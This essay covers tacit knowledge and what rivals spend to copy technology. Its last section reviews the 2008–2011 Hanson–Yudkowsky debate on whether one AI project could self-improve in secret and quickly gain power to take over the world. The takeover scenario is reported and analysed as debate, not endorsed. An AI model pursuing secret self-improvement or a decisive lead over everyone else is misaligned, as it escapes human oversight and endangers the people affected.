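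Collins lists three kinds of knowledge that people pick up through personal contact, besides guarded tricks and details that neither side thinks to raise. Visitors can see things that no one can put into words, such as the right amount of grease on a thread. They may also pick up an important habit without either side realising it. And people learn some skills, such as forming a sentence in their native language, by imitation, without anyone knowing how they do it. Collins thought this last kind played no real part in the sapphire work, because both groups already had the same general training.

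Visits also create trust, and news that something works is useful only to people who believe it. The Glasgow physicists were convinced after a few days in Moscow, even though they saw no high readings, because they had watched how carefully the Russians worked. That belief kept them going through months of failure.

Knowing how hard a task is also helps. Someone who expects to learn to ride a bicycle in a minute will soon decide that it is impossible. Collins suggested that scientists publish the difficulty of their work, for instance by reporting that a first success took 17 months and 165 attempts and that a new sample now takes about seven attempts. A rival could then tell an impossible task from a slow one without visiting the original laboratory.

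### Slower, but rarely stopped

Dennis, a historian writing for a CIA journal in 2013, accepts most of MacKenzie and Spinardi's account but calls a lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. A programme without it will fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but a determined country with enough money and time will probably succeed anyway. The table of first tests supports his view, since several of the countries in it had little or no help from people who had built a bomb before, and all succeeded.

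Skills that are scarce at first are often later built into products that people can buy. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. Early on, a laboratory typically depended on one technician with "golden hands" to make the reaction work. Manufacturers later built the procedure into a machine, so laboratory staff now only have to learn to use the machine. Something similar happened with particle accelerators. The Berkeley laboratory that invented the cyclotron had published a great deal about it, but in the 1930s even an outstanding physicist in Washington brought in one of the laboratory's graduates to be sure of building one. Companies now sell accelerators for industrial use.

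Buying equipment does not always remove the need for skill. Iraq began its nuclear programme in the mid-1970s. It had plenty of money, searched the published literature thoroughly and bought a great deal of equipment from Western companies, but it still had no bomb in 1991. Inspectors blamed a shortage of skilled people. That shortage was not the only obstacle, because Israel had bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, which pushed the programme towards a harder way of producing nuclear material.

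The delay can vary widely even within one field, as it did with the hydrogen bomb. The United States took seven years to get from its first atomic test to its first hydrogen bomb, while the Soviet Union took four, Britain five, China three and France eight. MacKenzie and Spinardi infer that tacit knowledge mattered less for this second step, partly because the designers they interviewed were more confident that theory could guide it. By then each country also had a laboratory staffed by people who had already built an atomic bomb.

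## What it costs to copy a rival, and why systems of many parts cost most

Economic theory long treated copying as cheap. *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) gave the classic argument that discovery takes risky research, but passing on the result often costs very little. If an inventor sells a discovery to a single customer, that customer can reproduce it "at little or no cost" and compete with the inventor. Secrecy helps only partly, because using the discovery reveals something about it, and employees take what they know to their next job.

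Information is also awkward to sell because buyers can't tell what it is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it without paying. Patents help, but Arrow doubted that any law could make everyone who benefits pay. He gave the example of tests showing that a certain metal resists high heat. Another inventor who hears this and tests chemically related metals has used the discovery without using the original metal.

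Arrow's reasoning applies well to a fact about a metal or a rule for ranking web pages, but much less well to a whole factory. In the 1970s economists began asking companies what copying had cost, and Hanson later drew on this kind of research in his debate with Yudkowsky.

### Teaching a willing partner

Copying is simplest to study when the technology's owner wants the copy to succeed. Teece (1977), in *Technology transfer by multinational firms*, measured the value of the resources companies used to move a manufacturing technology to a plant in another country. He counted the work of passing on and absorbing methods of organisation, manufacturing procedures and quality control, but not the knowledge contained in machines, blueprints and specifications.

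Across Teece's 26 projects, the transfer accounted for an average of 19% of total project costs, ranging from 2% to 59% (von Hippel, 1994, *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving*). Arrow's assumption is badly wrong at the top of this range, though nearly right at the bottom.

Von Hippel defines the "stickiness" of information as the extra spending needed to get it to a particular person in a form that person can use. This cost depends on what the receiver already knows and whether the owner charges for access, so the same information can be sticky for one company and not for another.

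A rival gets no help from the owner, so it would usually have to spend more than Teece's companies did. The sample may also leave out the hardest cases, because companies choose which technologies to send abroad and probably avoid those that look hopeless. Teece's *Time-Cost Tradeoffs* (1977) uses data from twenty international projects to show that companies could finish sooner by spending more, and that the extra cost of hurrying was higher where nobody had yet used the technology commercially. A single figure for imitation cost therefore assumes a particular speed.

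### What imitators spend

In 1981, Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published the first measurements of what rivals spend to copy a product. Mansfield describes in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* how they collected figures on 48 new products from large chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the northeastern United States. For 34 of the products, the figures come from imitations that competitors had already produced. For the other 14, the innovating firm estimated what an imitator would need.

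On average, imitating a product cost about 65% of what the originator had spent and took about 70% of the time. But for about half the products, imitation cost less than 40% or more than 90% of what the originator had spent. For about one in seven, it cost at least as much as the original. Mansfield says this was often because the originator had know-how, gained from long experience with similar products, that patents did not disclose and competitors could not easily get.

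These ratios include much more than the cost of working out a design. Mansfield and his colleagues counted everything from applied research to the factory and the start of marketing, and an imitator can't save much on a factory by knowing how someone else's works. Suppose the originator spent $4 million of its $10 million on the plant and the launch, and the imitator has to spend the same. The imitator then has $2.5 million of its $6.5 million left for research and development, or about 42% of the originator's $6 million. Knowledge from the originator would have saved well over half the research and development cost, although the imitator's total cost is only about a third lower.

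Patents made little difference to the cost of imitation. The firms estimated that a patent raised the cost of imitating a product by a median of 11%, though by about 30% for prescription drugs. Competitors imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years. For two of the unpatented products, a patent would have made imitation cheaper and faster, because the application would have disclosed information the company was keeping secret.

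### When rivals find out

Mansfield's imitation times start when the imitator begins its own research, so they cover the time to rebuild but not the time for information to leak. He estimated leak times separately in *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), using data from 100 American firms. He found that, on average, rivals learned of a company's decision to develop something within about 12 to 18 months. They generally knew in detail what a new product or process was and how it worked within about a year.

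Rivals learn less from a development decision than from a finished product, because the decision shows only that a competitor thinks the idea is worth paying for. But it can still give a rival a valuable head start. In a four-year project, rivals would typically hear of the decision before the work was half done. A rival that starts after fifteen months with no details to copy might need the full four years, and would finish fifteen months behind. A rival that waits for the details, which leak a year after the product is finished, and then needs 70% of the original time would finish nearly four years behind. These figures combine averages from different samples, so they are only illustrative, but they show why a company might start before it knows what it is copying.

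Citations give another measure of how knowledge spreads. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* reports that the most common delay before one firm cites another's scientific papers is 3.3 years, compared with 4.8 years for technology at the same companies. The gap may reflect incentives as much as the difference between general ideas and working technology, since scientists get credit for publishing first, while companies often gain by staying quiet. These delays can't be compared with Mansfield's, because a citation appears only after someone has used an idea and written up the work.

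### What companies thought protected them

Levin, Klevorick and colleagues surveyed a much wider range of industries in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (1987). They asked 650 senior research managers in 130 lines of business to rate how well various methods protected the advantages of a new process or product, on a scale from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective).

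| Method of protection | New processes | New products |
|---|---|---|
| Patents to prevent copying | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Secrecy | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Being first (lead time) | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Learning faster from production | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Sales and service | 4.6 | 5.6 |

Secrecy works better for a process than for a product because a company can keep a process inside the factory, while a competitor can buy the product and take it apart. Competitors could legally design around most patents. Drugs were the main exception, with a score of 6.5 for product patents, probably because it is easy to show that two molecules are identical and hard to show that two complicated machines work in essentially the same way.

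Levin and colleagues also asked what it would cost a competitor to duplicate an innovation, as a share of the originator's research and development spending. For a major new product without a patent, the median answer was between 51% and 75% in 58 of 127 industries, and between 76% and 100% in another 40. A typical unpatented product was cheaper to copy, at half the originator's spending or less in 67 industries. Major unpatented products usually took one to three years to duplicate, while typical ones more often took six months to a year.

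These answers are close to Mansfield's, but the evidence is weaker. The managers gave opinions about their industries, and managers in the same industry often disagreed. The survey also covered only firms with publicly traded shares, which excluded most start-ups.

In most industries, the managers thought that only three to five firms could duplicate a major innovation. A typical imitation cost therefore applies to a few well-prepared competitors and is a poor guide to what other firms would pay. Duplication cost and time had almost no correlation with how well lead time protected an industry, so a company can profit from being first even when copying is fairly cheap. A company that reaches the market a year early can spend that year winning customers and improving its production.

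### Hiring someone who knows

The managers rated independent research as the best way to learn about a competitor's technology, at 4.8 for processes and 5.0 for products. Hiring a competitor's research staff averaged only about 4, but the scores varied widely by industry. Hiring was rated the best way to learn about a new process in one group of 43 industries, averaging 5.1, but scored only 2.4 in another group of 19.

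Silicon Valley is the best-known place where technical staff move easily between competitors. In *Regional Advantage* (1994), AnnaLee Saxenian compared it with Route 128, the belt of technology companies around Boston. Californian engineers changed employers often and kept in touch with former colleagues, so technical knowledge spread through the region. The large Boston firms were more self-contained, and their staff tended to stay. Saxenian thought this difference in culture and organisation helped Silicon Valley adapt as the computer industry changed.

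The legal scholar Ronald Gilson offered another explanation in 1999. California law had made most non-compete agreements void since the nineteenth century, so an employer could not stop an engineer from leaving to join a competitor. Massachusetts courts would enforce such agreements. Both states protected trade secrets, but proving that someone has used a secret is much harder than proving that they have taken a job. Gilson thought the culture Saxenian described had developed partly because of California's rule on non-competes.

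Two regions are too few to separate the effect of the law from everything else that differed between them. Defence contracts, universities and the kinds of computer each region made could all have mattered. Still, both accounts plausibly explain why leak times might differ between places working on the same technology. A new employee can also shorten the rebuilding time by bringing tacit knowledge and a memory of what failed. But one person rarely knows a whole system, as the British physicists found when they left Los Alamos.

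Knowledge can also pass between companies without anyone changing jobs. Von Hippel (1988), in *The Sources of Innovation*, describes how engineers ask one another for help with specialised problems that no publication covers. The people most likely to know the answer often work for a direct competitor. An engineer who refuses to help may get no help next time. Steel producers were among the companies whose engineers traded know-how this way.

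Such exchanges spread knowledge selectively. The economist Evgenii Fadeev argues that it mostly flows through particular business relationships, such as those with suppliers and customers, and that companies have considerable control over who receives it. Fadeev gives the example of an IBM patent that later patents cited 218 times, with 94% of the citations coming from one company, Amkor Technology. The total alone is therefore a misleading measure of how widely the invention spread. Fadeev also finds that deliberate sharing has declined substantially over time, so leak times from the 1980s may be a poor guide to later decades.

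### Being able to use what leaks

A company that hears a useful secret still has to understand it. In 1990 Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal called this ability absorptive capacity and argued that it depends largely on what the company already knows. Von Hippel explains that this knowledge includes basic skills, a shared technical language, and what staff have learned from their own research, manufacturing and marketing. Doing research therefore makes a company better at using other people's discoveries, as well as producing its own.

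Some evidence comes from farming, where Robert Evenson and Yoav Kislev found that "little knowledge is borrowed if no indigenous search takes place". Hybrid corn shows one reason. The method for producing it was general, but a variety bred for one district might fail in another with different soil, rainfall or insects. Local research stations and seed companies had to breed their own varieties, even though they knew that the method worked and how to use it.

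Absorptive capacity helps explain why the managers in Levin's survey rated independent research so highly as a way to learn about competitors. One manager said that working out what a competitor had done could also help with the company's other research. Mansfield likewise reports that companies and countries that spend heavily on research tend to quickly adopt technologies that others invented.

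Published imitation costs leave out most of this preparation because they start with the work on the copy, after the years of research that made a company able to attempt it. The originator's costs also start with the product in question, so the comparison is reasonable between two established competitors but misleading for a newcomer. Suppose an established rival spends $6.5 million on a copy after spending $1 million a year on related research for ten years. A newcomer that had to pay for equivalent preparation would spend $16.5 million on the same product, more than two and a half times as much.

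### Getting every choice right

Some products in Levin's survey were very expensive to duplicate even though patents gave them little protection. They included guided missiles, food-processing machinery, electric welding equipment and industrial gears. Levin and colleagues thought these products were probably too complex to copy just by taking one apart. They did not test this explanation, but a simple calculation shows how it could work.

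Suppose that a rival has to copy n design choices, gets each one right with probability p, and ends up with a working product only if all of them are right. If the mistakes are independent, then

$$\text{chance of a working copy} = p^n$$

If a rival has a 95% chance of getting each choice right, its copy of a product with 5 choices will work 77% of the time. The chance is 36% with 20 choices and 0.6% with 100. At 100 choices, the rival would need 169 complete attempts on average to get one that works. To have a 50% chance of succeeding on the first attempt, it would have to get each choice right 99.3% of the time.

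The calculation treats a team's success on each choice as independent of its success on the others. In practice, a skilled team is likely to get most choices right, and a team that misunderstands the design will make many related mistakes. If half of all rivals get each choice right 99.9% of the time and the other half only 90.1%, the average is still 95%, but about 45% of rivals now get all 100 choices right on the first attempt, nearly all of them from the better half. Complexity then delays weak competitors far more than strong ones, which fits the managers' view that only a few firms could copy a major innovation.

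Total failure is also an extreme assumption. A rival that copies 100 choices with 95% accuracy gets 95 of them right on average. If each choice works separately and adds the same amount to performance, the copy is 95% as good as the original. Most products fall between these two extremes. In the lasers that Collins studied, roughly shaped electrodes worked perfectly well, but one wire of the wrong length stopped the whole machine. A company can also decide to copy only some of what a competitor does. *How Much to Copy?* (Csaszar and Siggelkow, 2010) examines that decision directly.

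### When one mistake spoils the rest

In *Imitation of complex strategies* (2000), Jan Rivkin of Harvard used a mathematical model of business strategy to study the cases between total failure and harmless error. The model describes a strategy by N, the number of decisions a company makes, and K, the number of other decisions that affect how well each one works. Rivkin left out the usual barriers to imitation, such as scarce resources or threats from the leader, to see whether complexity alone could protect a successful company.

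Ten yes-or-no decisions give 1,024 possible strategies. If K is 0, the decisions don't affect one another, and a wrong choice affects only its own contribution, a tenth of the total. If K is 4, a wrong choice changes five of the ten contributions on average, because it also affects four other decisions. If K is 9, every contribution changes, so a rival with nine choices right and one wrong does about as well as a company that chose at random. Rivkin found that small errors like this greatly reduced performance when decisions interacted strongly.

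A rival that makes a mistake might try to improve its copy one change at a time. This always works when K is 0, because the company can find the better option for each decision without considering the others. When decisions interact strongly, the rival can reach a strategy that any one change would make worse, even though a very different strategy would be much better. When N is 10 and K is 9, about 93 of the 1,024 strategies are better than every strategy one change away, and only one of those 93 is the best overall. Trying every strategy is feasible with 10 decisions, but with 100 there are more than 10³⁰ strategies to try.

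Complexity can also make it hard for a company to copy its own success, for example when it opens a second factory. Rivkin (2001), in *Reproducing knowledge*, found that simple strategies are easy for both the company and its rivals to reproduce, while very intricate ones are hard for both. The company's advantage is greatest at moderate complexity, as long as it has better information than its rivals. It can then correct the few errors that matter, while a rival doesn't know which ones they are.

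The model assigns the effects of each decision at random, which makes it a hard test for an imitator. Engineers usually know which parts of a design affect one another, so they can search more effectively than if they changed one thing at a time. Researchers also have less evidence about real companies than about simulated ones. Posen et al. (2020) point out in *A contingency perspective on imitation strategies* that researchers have paid more attention to why firms imitate than to how well they do afterwards.

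### Knowing the parts but not the machine

In *Architectural Innovation* (1990), Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark studied companies that made photolithography equipment, the machines that print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. The industry went through several generations of machines that used many of the same parts but fitted them together differently. In almost every generation a new company took the lead, although the old leaders were experienced and had spent heavily on research.

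One of those leaders was Kasper Instruments, which made machines that pressed a patterned mask against the wafer. Newer machines held the mask a tiny distance away, so the mechanism that set the gap became much more important and had to work well with the rest of the machine. Kasper's version did not hold the gap accurately enough. Its engineers examined a successful Canon machine, recognised the parts and dismissed it as a copy of a Kasper design, missing the changes in how the parts worked together.

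Kasper had a sample of Canon's competing machine, staff who knew the technology, and good reason to study it. Kasper's failure suggests that related knowledge does not always make copying easier, since the engineers' experience with the old design seems to have led them to focus on the wrong things. A newcomer might have examined the machine more carefully. But Henderson and Clark studied only one industry, and Kasper was also defending its own approach, so pride may have been as much of a problem as complexity.

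### How standard interfaces make copying easier

A system with many parts is much easier to build if people can finish and test small groups of parts separately. Herbert Simon illustrated this in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) with two imaginary watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Tempus adds the parts one after another, and his unfinished watch falls apart whenever a customer interrupts him. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger group, and joins ten larger groups into a watch. When a customer interrupts Hora, he loses only the group he is working on.

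If a watchmaker has a 1% chance of being interrupted each time he adds a part, Tempus completes a watch in only about 43 of every million attempts and needs some 2.3 million steps per finished watch. Hora completes about nine of every ten groups he starts and needs about 1,170 steps per watch. That makes him almost 2,000 times faster, though Simon's rougher estimate was 4,000. The two watches are equally complicated, and the whole difference comes from Hora's stable groups.

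Suppose a rival copies each of 100 choices with 95% accuracy. If it can only test the finished product, it needs 169 attempts on average, or about 16,900 choices in all. If it can test each part separately and replace the ones that fail, it needs only about 105 choices. A standard interface makes this possible by specifying what a part must do for the rest of the system, so an engineer can test the part on its own.

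An interface also lets a rival buy parts. If 95 of the 100 parts are for sale and certain to work together, the rival has to copy only the other five, and its chance of success on the first attempt rises from 0.6% to 77%. The difficulty of copying a product therefore depends less on its total number of parts than on how many the rival must make itself and how strongly those parts interact.

IBM's personal computer, which went on sale in 1981, is an example. IBM designed it quickly by buying the processor from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft, and both companies could sell to others. The main obstacle for competitors was a small IBM program that connected the operating system to the machine. Copyright prevented them from copying it, so engineers at Compaq, a new company in Texas, wrote one that behaved the same way. Compaq announced a compatible computer in November 1982, about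 fifteen months after IBM announced the original.

Using standard parts saved IBM time, but it also saved time for the companies that copied IBM. Ethiraj, Levinthal and Roy found the same trade-off in simulations, where modular designs helped companies innovate but also helped rivals catch up. Leaders kept their advantage longer when the modules still partly depended on one another. Even a fully modular design helps a rival only if someone will sell it the parts, as Intel did for Compaq.

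## The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate about AI, 2008 to 2011

In November 2008 Robin Hanson asked readers of Overcoming Bias, the blog he then shared with Eliezer Yudkowsky, to imagine a company called UberTool. It makes tools that help it make better tools, and keeps the improvements to itself until it can enter almost any industry and win. Hanson asked what could persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He had AI in mind. Yudkowsky thought that a small team might build a program able to improve its own design, and that within weeks the program might go from unnoticed to able to take over the world. They called this "foom".

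*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts and a transcript of a live debate from 2011. Both men thought machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, and Hanson accepted that it might make the whole economy grow much faster. They disagreed about whether one project could leave all the others behind. Hanson saw a less than 1% chance that a hand-written AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, while Yudkowsky put the chance at more than 10%.

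### Engelbart's head start

Hanson's real-life example of UberTool was the team of Douglas Engelbart, an American computer pioneer. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at intellectual work, including the work of improving computers. In 1968 his team showed about a thousand computer professionals a mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email, decades before most people used any of them.

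Few teams have had so many of the right ideas so early, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson argued in *Friendly Teams* (2008) that the problem was not a shortage of key insights. Useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people building and using the tools. He therefore doubted that Engelbart would have done much better if he had travelled forward in time and seen a demonstration of modern software. Like a European potter with a Chinese cup, Engelbart would have seen the finished product without learning most of what he needed to make it.

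Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have pulled ahead, but gave different reasons in *Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive*. One was that the tools helped with only a small part of the work. The hard part of writing happens in the writer's head. If Engelbart expected easier editing to make writers 20% more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of their effort went into struggling with the typewriter, the real gain would be 2%.

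The other reason was that most of the progress a company uses comes from outside. If a team produces 1% of the progress it depends on, making the team 50% more productive speeds up its overall progress by only 0.5%.

Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear reactor. In a reactor, k is the average number of neutrons from one splitting atom that go on to split another. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. The first reactor, in December 1942, ran with a k of just 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. For a company, k would measure how much further improvement each improvement brings. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a 50% gain in productivity leads to another 10% and then another 1%, for a total of about 67%. That is of little use against an outside world with a thousand times as many people. A tool that was itself a mind might do more and more of the research that people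 outside the company had been doing, and k might then rise above 1.

Engelbart's story fits both explanations, so it isn't evidence for one over the other. It is also only one case, and Engelbart did not try to keep his inventions to himself or build a business empire on them. His ideas did spread widely, as Yudkowsky noted of the computer mouse.

### What makes competitors unequal

In *Friendliness Factors*, Hanson listed fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead when several firms are developing a product such as the next lawnmower or mobile phone. The gap tends to be larger when quality depends on a few crucial choices, a condition he called "lumpy design". It tends to be smaller when information leaks, when firms share standards that help them use it, and when they buy parts from one another.

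Yudkowsky objected to Hanson's use of the word "friendliness", but agreed with every factor on the list after Hanson reworded the post. He added several more, including how quickly a competitor's output makes that competitor better at producing the next output. They therefore broadly agreed on what determines a lead, but disagreed about how lumpy AI would be, how much would leak and how much its developers would share.

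Hanson's historical evidence came from three accelerations in growth: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Humans displaced their nearest relatives almost completely. He thought the gains from farming were split about equally between the first farmers, who spread into new territory, and neighbours who copied them. Edinburgh benefited from being early in the Industrial Revolution but did not come to dominate the world. Hanson attributed this decline in the early movers' advantage mainly to information leaking more easily. Three events are very few to establish a trend, and he later described them as useful but weak evidence.

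### Architecture and content

By December 2008 Hanson had reduced the disagreement to whether AI improves mainly through architecture or content. In *Wrapping Up* he defined a system's architecture as its most important and least modular features, and its content as its small modular ones. If AI improves mainly by accumulating content, and developers share standards, the whole industry could grow very quickly without any one project getting far ahead. If a few changes of architecture matter much more than everything else, the team that finds them could get far ahead of the others.

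Yudkowsky thought that intelligence depended on deep insights. He defined an insight as a piece of knowledge that makes a wide range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did in physics. At the 2011 debate he guessed that researchers needed about ten more to build an AI: "Definitely not one. Not a thousand. Probably not a hundred either." He had looked through an encyclopedia of cognitive science and compared what researchers already understood with what they didn't. He gave the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality as an example of one insight, and admitted that his estimate was intuitive.

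He also argued from the size of the human genome, which holds about 750 megabytes of information. He estimated that at least 90% of it was junk, leaving at most 75 megabytes for the design of the entire body, including the brain. This limits how much design a newborn brain can contain, but 75 megabytes is still enough for many small tricks. The argument also leaves out everything a child learns. Hanson said that babies inherit a good deal of information about which patterns to look for, and that adults then teach them much of the rest.

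Hanson had worked in AI research for nine years. He said that older researchers in the field generally felt that new architectures were old ones rearranged under new names. He also cited studies of innovation in general. Locomotives, for example, became faster and more efficient through many small improvements. Yudkowsky accepted that progress might look like this later on, but expected some very large insights at the beginning.

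Part of the dispute was about words. Hanson granted that a brain-sized machine could be vastly more powerful than a brain, but said he would call most of the difference "content" where Yudkowsky might call it "architecture". A million small improvements to how a system thinks could be called either. The number of improvements would still matter, because one team is much more likely to find ten insights before its rivals than to find a million.

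Hanson accepted that one kind of AI could arrive all at once. Scientists might scan a human brain and simulate it on a computer, which he called whole-brain emulation. The simulation would be useless until it was correct, and then it would have everything the person knew. If computing was cheap by then, the first team to succeed could immediately run many copies and gain a big lead. Hanson thought this fairly unlikely, because he expected computing to still be expensive when the other technologies were ready.

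### Eurisko and Cyc

Both men admired Eurisko, a program by the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat that could modify its own rules. Its progress slowed and then stopped. Lenat concluded that the program had too little knowledge, and in 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write down everyday knowledge by hand in a form a computer could reason with. He hoped Cyc would eventually have enough knowledge to read and learn on its own.

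Hanson thought that anyone who admired Eurisko should take seriously the conclusion of its creator, Lenat, that knowledge matters a great deal. If it mattered nearly as much as Lenat believed, Hanson expected serious AI projects to import the knowledge Cyc had collected.

Yudkowsky replied that nearly all of Cyc's knowledge was fake. He proposed a test in which a programmer replaces every English name in a program with a meaningless symbol. The chess computer Deep Blue would play just as well afterwards. In Cyc, a statement that Paris is the capital of France, for example, would become a few linked symbols with nothing to connect them to a city. Hanson answered that people would fail too. If someone replaced every word you heard or spoke with a random one, you could no longer hold a conversation, although you would know as much as before.

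Hanson and Yudkowsky were still arguing about Cyc in 2011. Yudkowsky said that it was supposed to take off once it had enough knowledge, and that it hadn't. Hanson said that nobody had known how much knowledge was enough. This defence makes Lenat's theory hard to test, since any failure can mean that Cyc needed more facts. Eurisko isn't clear evidence for either man, because it may have stalled for lack of knowledge or for lack of a better way of learning.

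Cyc never became the shared foundation Lenat had planned. Large language models learned most of their content from ordinary text. In 2008 Hanson had called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right mathematical architecture. He was right that AI would need an enormous amount of content, but badly wrong about where it could come from. Yudkowsky made a comparable mistake. He had emphatically rejected neural networks, the technology behind these models. He thought researchers needed to understand intelligence before building it, and said in 2011 that throwing computers at the problem was not the answer.

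### Trading what machines have learned

Yudkowsky also expected large leads because AI systems with different designs would struggle to share what they had learned. Two programs that see an apple for the first time will each form a concept of it, but in a form the other can't readily use. Letting a new program learn from examples is usually easier than importing another program's knowledge. Yudkowsky noted that in 2008 nobody could buy a standard package of learned knowledge and plug it into a new AI. In the 2011 debate he compared AI projects to species, which share genes only among their own members.

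This would help a leader even without secrecy, because rivals could know exactly what a system had learned and still have to repeat all the learning.

Hanson replied in *Shared AI Wins* that Yudkowsky was describing an immature field. New technologies, he argued, usually begin in many incompatible forms, as cars did when some ran on steam, and then settle on a common design. A car industry has to worry about filling stations, which the inventor of the first car could ignore. Academic researchers had little reason to make their programs compatible because they were rewarded for writing papers. Companies with customers would try much harder to do so, and a lone developer who started from scratch would rarely beat a group whose members could build on one another's improvements.

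The IBM personal computer supports Hanson's account of how industries develop, since common parts helped Compaq catch up quickly. But even when parts share a standard interface, the knowledge inside one may not make sense inside another. Yudkowsky's objection was about that internal knowledge, and researchers could not test it properly until they had trained systems to compare.

### Chimpanzees and New York

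Yudkowsky's favourite evidence for the power of architecture was the difference between chimpanzees and humans. By his figures, they share 95% of their DNA, and a chimpanzee's brain has nearly all the same areas as a human's in about a quarter of the volume. The two lines separated about five million years ago, which he thought too little time for evolution to build complicated new machinery. Yet chimpanzees do no science. If one small change in design had made so much difference, he saw no reason why another could not.

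Hanson thought culture explained most of it. Once humans had language, they could pass on discoveries and add to them, so their abilities grew over thousands of generations without further changes to the brain. He also suggested that chimpanzees could do many jobs in human society if they were willing to take orders, which most animals are not. Yudkowsky brought up Kanzi, an ape who picked up symbols as an infant while researchers were trying to teach his mother. (He called Kanzi a chimpanzee, but Kanzi was a bonobo, a closely related species.) Kanzi grew up among people and learned a great deal, but he never learned to do science.

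Hanson granted that something important had changed in humans, but he asked how many similar changes remained for an AI team to find. That number can't be inferred from one evolutionary event.

The chimpanzee comparison is also little evidence of how long a lead in AI would last, though it is much better evidence that one step can be enormously valuable. Chimpanzees could not copy the human advantage because it depended on inherited differences in the brain. An AI team's rivals have brains like its own, so they can probably understand an insight if they hear about it.

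Hanson preferred to compare a mind to New York City. In a 2010 post he estimated that the New York area held over 30% of the value of all real estate in developed countries in 2002. The figures he quotes give about 27%, but either share is large for an area equal to a square 52 miles across. Nobody designed the whole city or fully understands why it works. A planner could lay out a better city in the desert, with the roads and subways in the right places, and hardly anyone would move there. New York is valuable because of the thousands of particular things that people do in it.

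Yudkowsky said that intelligence was more like a car, a machine with a particular function. He added that the brain seemed to have several major systems doing particular jobs, much as the body has one large heart rather than a hundred small ones.

New York is an awkward example for Hanson in another way, because the many small things that make the city valuable also make it very hard to copy. He also said that large cities grow larger partly because they start out large. An AI project with far more content than any other might keep its lead for the same reasons. Hanson avoided this conclusion by assuming developers would share much of their content.

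### Twenty insights

In *Wrapping Up* Hanson tried to work out what Yudkowsky's scenario would require. He imagined twenty deep insights in a row, each of which makes the system twice as effective and so just able to find the next one. Together they multiply its effectiveness by

$$2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$$

or about a million. Hanson said this would be "nowhere near enough" and that there would have to be many more insights, or much more powerful ones. With only the ten insights that Yudkowsky later guessed, doubling would give a factor of 1,024. Each of the ten would have to make the system four times as effective to reach the same million.

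Hanson did not explain why a million was too small, but a rough comparison makes his view understandable. Suppose the system starts out as capable as one person, and the rest of the world has six billion people. After twenty doublings it can do the work of about a million people, or one six-thousandth of what the rest of the world can do. It would need 33 doublings to overtake everyone else.

Yudkowsky did not think that minds add up this way. He said that six billion humans are not six billion times as smart as one human, and that four chimpanzees, whose brains together are about as large as a human's, are no match for one person. He thought that hiring twice as many researchers produces twice as many papers but not twice as much scientific progress. If he was right, one mind a million times better might be far more than enough. The sum depends heavily on how many ordinary minds a better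 mind is worth, and neither of them had a way to measure that.

The calculation also treats effectiveness as a single number, which Hanson doubted was possible for AI because one system might be excellent at some tasks and poor at others. Twenty insights that each doubled performance at a different task would not make the system a million times better at anything.

A millionfold improvement does not have to produce a large lead. Suppose it comes from twenty insights that each give a twofold improvement. If rivals learn each insight before the leader finds the next, they are never more than a factor of two behind, and everyone ends up a million times better than at the start. If rivals learn none of the twenty and find none themselves, they end up a million times behind.

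### Secrets in the basement

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person in late June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. They argued over whether the first movers in AI would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists had. Before the debate, 45 people in the audience thought they would and 40 did not. Afterwards, 32 thought so and 33 did not, and twenty fewer people had an opinion.

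Yudkowsky described a small team that uses everyone else's published research, adds a few insights of its own and tells nobody. He said that the Singularity Institute, the research organisation he worked for, planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped that others would publish theirs. When asked, he suggested that the small team would release nothing until it was finished.

Hanson thought that such secrecy would usually fail. A software company that moves to Silicon Valley accepts that some of its secrets will leak, because it learns from its neighbours' leaks in return. Yudkowsky replied that these leaks were a side effect, not a deliberate trade. He asked for an example of an industry whose members share innovations with each other and can punish anyone who takes without giving. Von Hippel studied steel engineers who traded favours with competitors, and they are a fairly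 close example.

Yudkowsky also said that organisations could keep secrets if they spent a bit more money, and that the US National Security Agency managed to. Two years later Edward Snowden, a contractor, gave journalists a large collection of the agency's documents. Hanson asked Yudkowsky why companies didn't keep more secrets if it was so cheap. Levin's survey suggests an answer, since managers generally thought that being first protected a new product better than secrecy did.

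### One large secret or thirty small ones

Towards the end of the evening, an audience member suggested that one key idea leaks more easily than a vast database of usefully linked knowledge. The suggestion is a problem for both sides. If AI depends on a few short insights, as Yudkowsky believed, rivals can learn them quickly. If it depends on a mass of content, as Hanson believed, rivals may take much longer to obtain it.

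Hanson answered that the issue was how many insights were important, not how fast they leaked. If a team has thirty insights that its rivals lack, but the rivals have thirty that it lacks, its overall advantage may be small. If only one insight matters, it is more likely that one team will at some point have it while the others don't.

Some invented figures show what he meant. If each of the thirty insights makes a system 10% better, all thirty together make it about 17 times better, because 1.1³⁰ is about 17.4. If two teams each have thirty such insights, neither is ahead, even if their insights are different. If one team has 33 and the other 30, the first team's system is only 33% better. But if a single insight gives the whole seventeenfold improvement and only one team has it, that team's system is 17 times better.

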